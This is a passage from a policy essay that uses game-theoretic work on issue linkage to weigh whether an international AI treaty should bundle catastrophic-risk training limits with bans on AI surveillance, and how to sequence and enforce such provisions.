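Pooling enforcement power helps only when one issue has more than it needs. If the two issues were identical, linking them would double both the temptation to cheat and the penalty for cheating, so compliance would not improve, as Conconi's 2018 survey explains. There may also be no spare enforcement power if governments can adjust how strict each half is, because they may already have made the catastrophic-risk half as strict as they can enforce. The survey describes a model of trade and environmental policy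 by the economist Nuno Limão, in which linking independent issues strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the other. Linkage in an AI treaty might similarly lead to a stricter surveillance ban but looser training limits.

#### Substitutes and complements

The result changes if the issues affect each other's value. Two issues are substitutes for a government if success on one makes success on the other less valuable to it, and complements if it makes success on the other more valuable. For a government that fears foreign manipulation, a ban on manipulating whole populations with AI and a prohibition on building systems capable of it could be substitutes, because either would provide much of the protection it wants. For a government that fears an AI-enabled seizure of power, a surveillance ban and a prohibition on systems that secretly serve one person could be complements, because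 each closes a gap the other leaves open.

Linking substitutes creates additional enforcement power. A government that loses both protections at once suffers more than the sum of the two separate losses, because neither is left to make up for the other. Linking complements does not reduce enforcement power. Cheating on two complements at once is especially tempting, but a government can do that whether or not the agreements are linked, so the agreements have to deter it in either case. Spagnolo drew the opposite conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, but rejected it in the 2001 revision.

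Linking complements can still do harm if it stops governments from giving the two issues to separate agencies. If a privacy regulator oversaw police AI, a safety inspectorate oversaw training runs, and neither answered to the other, a government would find it harder to break both sets of rules at once. In Spagnolo's model, a law requiring parliament to approve any change to the agencies' mandates is enough to make their independence credible. Where one party controls parliament and the agencies, separating the agencies would achieve little. The harm also depends on the two issues having similar amounts of spare enforcement power, so that pooling it would gain little.

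Spagnolo concludes that, apart from this exception, a single agreement covering every issue is best. The model leaves out the burdens of negotiation and complexity, and it assumes that governments can detect each other's cheating. Governments can easily hide surveillance, so the conclusion is less reliable for a bundled AI treaty.

### Suspending one half for a breach of the other

Rights advocates have a good reason to look to the safety provisions for penalties. If a rival resumes dangerous training, a government can threaten to do the same, but it cannot punish another government for spying on that country's citizens by spying on its own. The penalty for breaking a surveillance ban therefore has to come from somewhere else.

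*Linkage Politics*, a study of repeated games, describes how cheating in a domestic relationship can trigger a breakdown of international cooperation. A bundled treaty could make this deliberate, so that a government that broke its promise to its own citizens would lose something it wanted from other states. The effect would depend on what the others suspended:

| What the others suspend | What the violator loses | Danger to the others |
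| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own training limits | Protection from their systems | A greater risk of catastrophe for everyone |
| Their inspections of the violator | Almost nothing | They know less about its training runs |
| The violator's inspections of them | Assurance that they are complying | It may assume the worst and resume training |
| Benefits such as funding, votes or access to chips | The value of the benefits | Fewer penalties left for a breach of the safety rules |

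Suspending benefits is the safest of these. Suppose a frontier power receives a benefit worth 3, in addition to what it gains from C and U, and would lose it for breaking the surveillance ban. It would still gain 4 by cheating on U but would now lose 5, so it complies. If cheating on U is worth 6, it gives up the benefit and continues the surveillance, but it still has reason to comply with C, because by cheating on C it would gain 2 and lose 5. The power then loses one benefit over the surveillance dispute, and the safety rules stay in place.

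If a surveillance dispute could suspend the safety rules, a 5% chance of suspension each year would mean about a 40% chance over ten years. Such disputes would be likely, because governments disagree about what counts as mass surveillance and the evidence is often secret. A frontier power that wanted to resume training could also use a rival's surveillance as an excuse, and most would have some to point to.

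Drafters therefore need to address suspension explicitly, because general treaty law could otherwise let members suspend or end the whole treaty over a serious surveillance breach. They could write that the training limits and inspections stay in force even if a member breaches the use bans, and that members may withdraw listed benefits only after an independent body has found a violation. World trade rules similarly discourage members from retaliating in one area of trade for a violation in another, as Spagnolo notes.

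A simpler rule would forbid states from punishing a breach of one half with penalties under the other. Conconi's 2001 paper calls such a rule "separation" and finds that it can hurt or help cooperation. It hurts by removing a way to punish states that refuse to cooperate. It can help by making partial cooperation harder to sustain, which discourages free riding because a free rider needs the other states to keep cooperating without it. In an AI agreement, separation would protect the safety rules from disputes over surveillance, but a leading AI power could then break the surveillance ban with little consequence.

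### Hard bargaining over lasting agreements

Strong penalties and long commitments also make an agreement harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, so an agreement is easier to enforce. But they will also live with its terms for longer, which gives them a reason to hold out for better ones.

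Suppose that F2 could get a weaker surveillance article by delaying the treaty for a year. F2 would lose 3 from the delay and gain 0.5 from the weaker article in every year of the treaty. If the treaty lasts five years, F2 gains 2.5, which is less than it loses, so it has no reason to delay. If the treaty lasts twenty years, F2 gains 10 and will hold out. R can make the same calculation about a stronger article, and both may then delay, each waiting for the other to give in.

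A prohibition on dangerous AI has to last for decades, and a surveillance article in the same agreement would probably last as long. Governments would therefore fight harder over that article than over one that expired after five years. Negotiators could let the bans on uses such as surveillance expire or come up for review sooner than the safety rules. That might produce an agreement faster, but rights advocates would have to win the same argument again at every review.

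Fearon also distinguishes bargaining over new benefits from renegotiation, in which a state threatens to stop cooperating unless the others change the existing terms. Tying the two sets of provisions together makes such threats more dangerous. A government that wanted looser surveillance rules could threaten to leave the safety rules as well, and the others might give in because they need its participation in the safety rules.

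### Which half to negotiate first

In the four-party example, the final membership is the same whichever half the parties negotiate first. F1, F2 and R accept C, and R and D accept U. The order still affects who gets protection first and what each side can demand later.

Negotiating safety first makes it easier for F2 to join, because F2 gains 3 from C and does not have to give up any surveillance. However, rights advocates can then no longer withhold C. R's threat to reject C was doubtful anyway, so this loss is serious only if the frontier powers need D.

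A safety agreement could also strengthen F2's position in later talks on surveillance. Conconi's survey describes Brian Copeland's finding that countries that export polluting goods prefer to settle free trade before pollution, because free trade indirectly commits them to pollute more and so strengthens their position in the later talks. Similarly, a government that had built monitoring systems to comply with C could argue that limits on surveillance would interfere with its safety duties. Including privacy limits on those systems in the first treaty would weaken that argument.

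Negotiating safety first is better if the danger is close, the frontier powers are ready to accept real limits, and withholding C would not have changed their position on surveillance. R can keep some leverage by holding back something other than C, such as market access or chip-making equipment, until the talks on U. R would have to be able to withhold it without much harm to itself, or the threat would be as doubtful as the threat to reject C.

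Negotiating rights first gives R and D a surveillance ban that benefits their residents even if Washington and Beijing never join. But this order also uses up leverage. D accepts C only in exchange for U, so once it has U it has no reason to accept C. Losing D's acceptance of C would be serious if developers could move dangerous training to D, and minor otherwise.

Europe has already partly followed this order, with the EU's bans and the Council of Europe's convention. Neither has led the frontier powers to accept catastrophic-risk prohibitions, although that was not their purpose. A coalition formed around rights can persuade a frontier power to join a later safety agreement only if its members have something that power wants, and their agreement with each other about surveillance is not enough.

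Negotiating the rights provisions first makes more sense when the frontier powers are deadlocked over safety, because a surveillance treaty then has no safety agreement to delay. This approach also requires a ban that works without the frontier powers and, if D is needed in C, another way to bring it in, such as development benefits. If the frontier powers later become willing to negotiate on safety, R would gain little by making them wait for the surveillance treaty.
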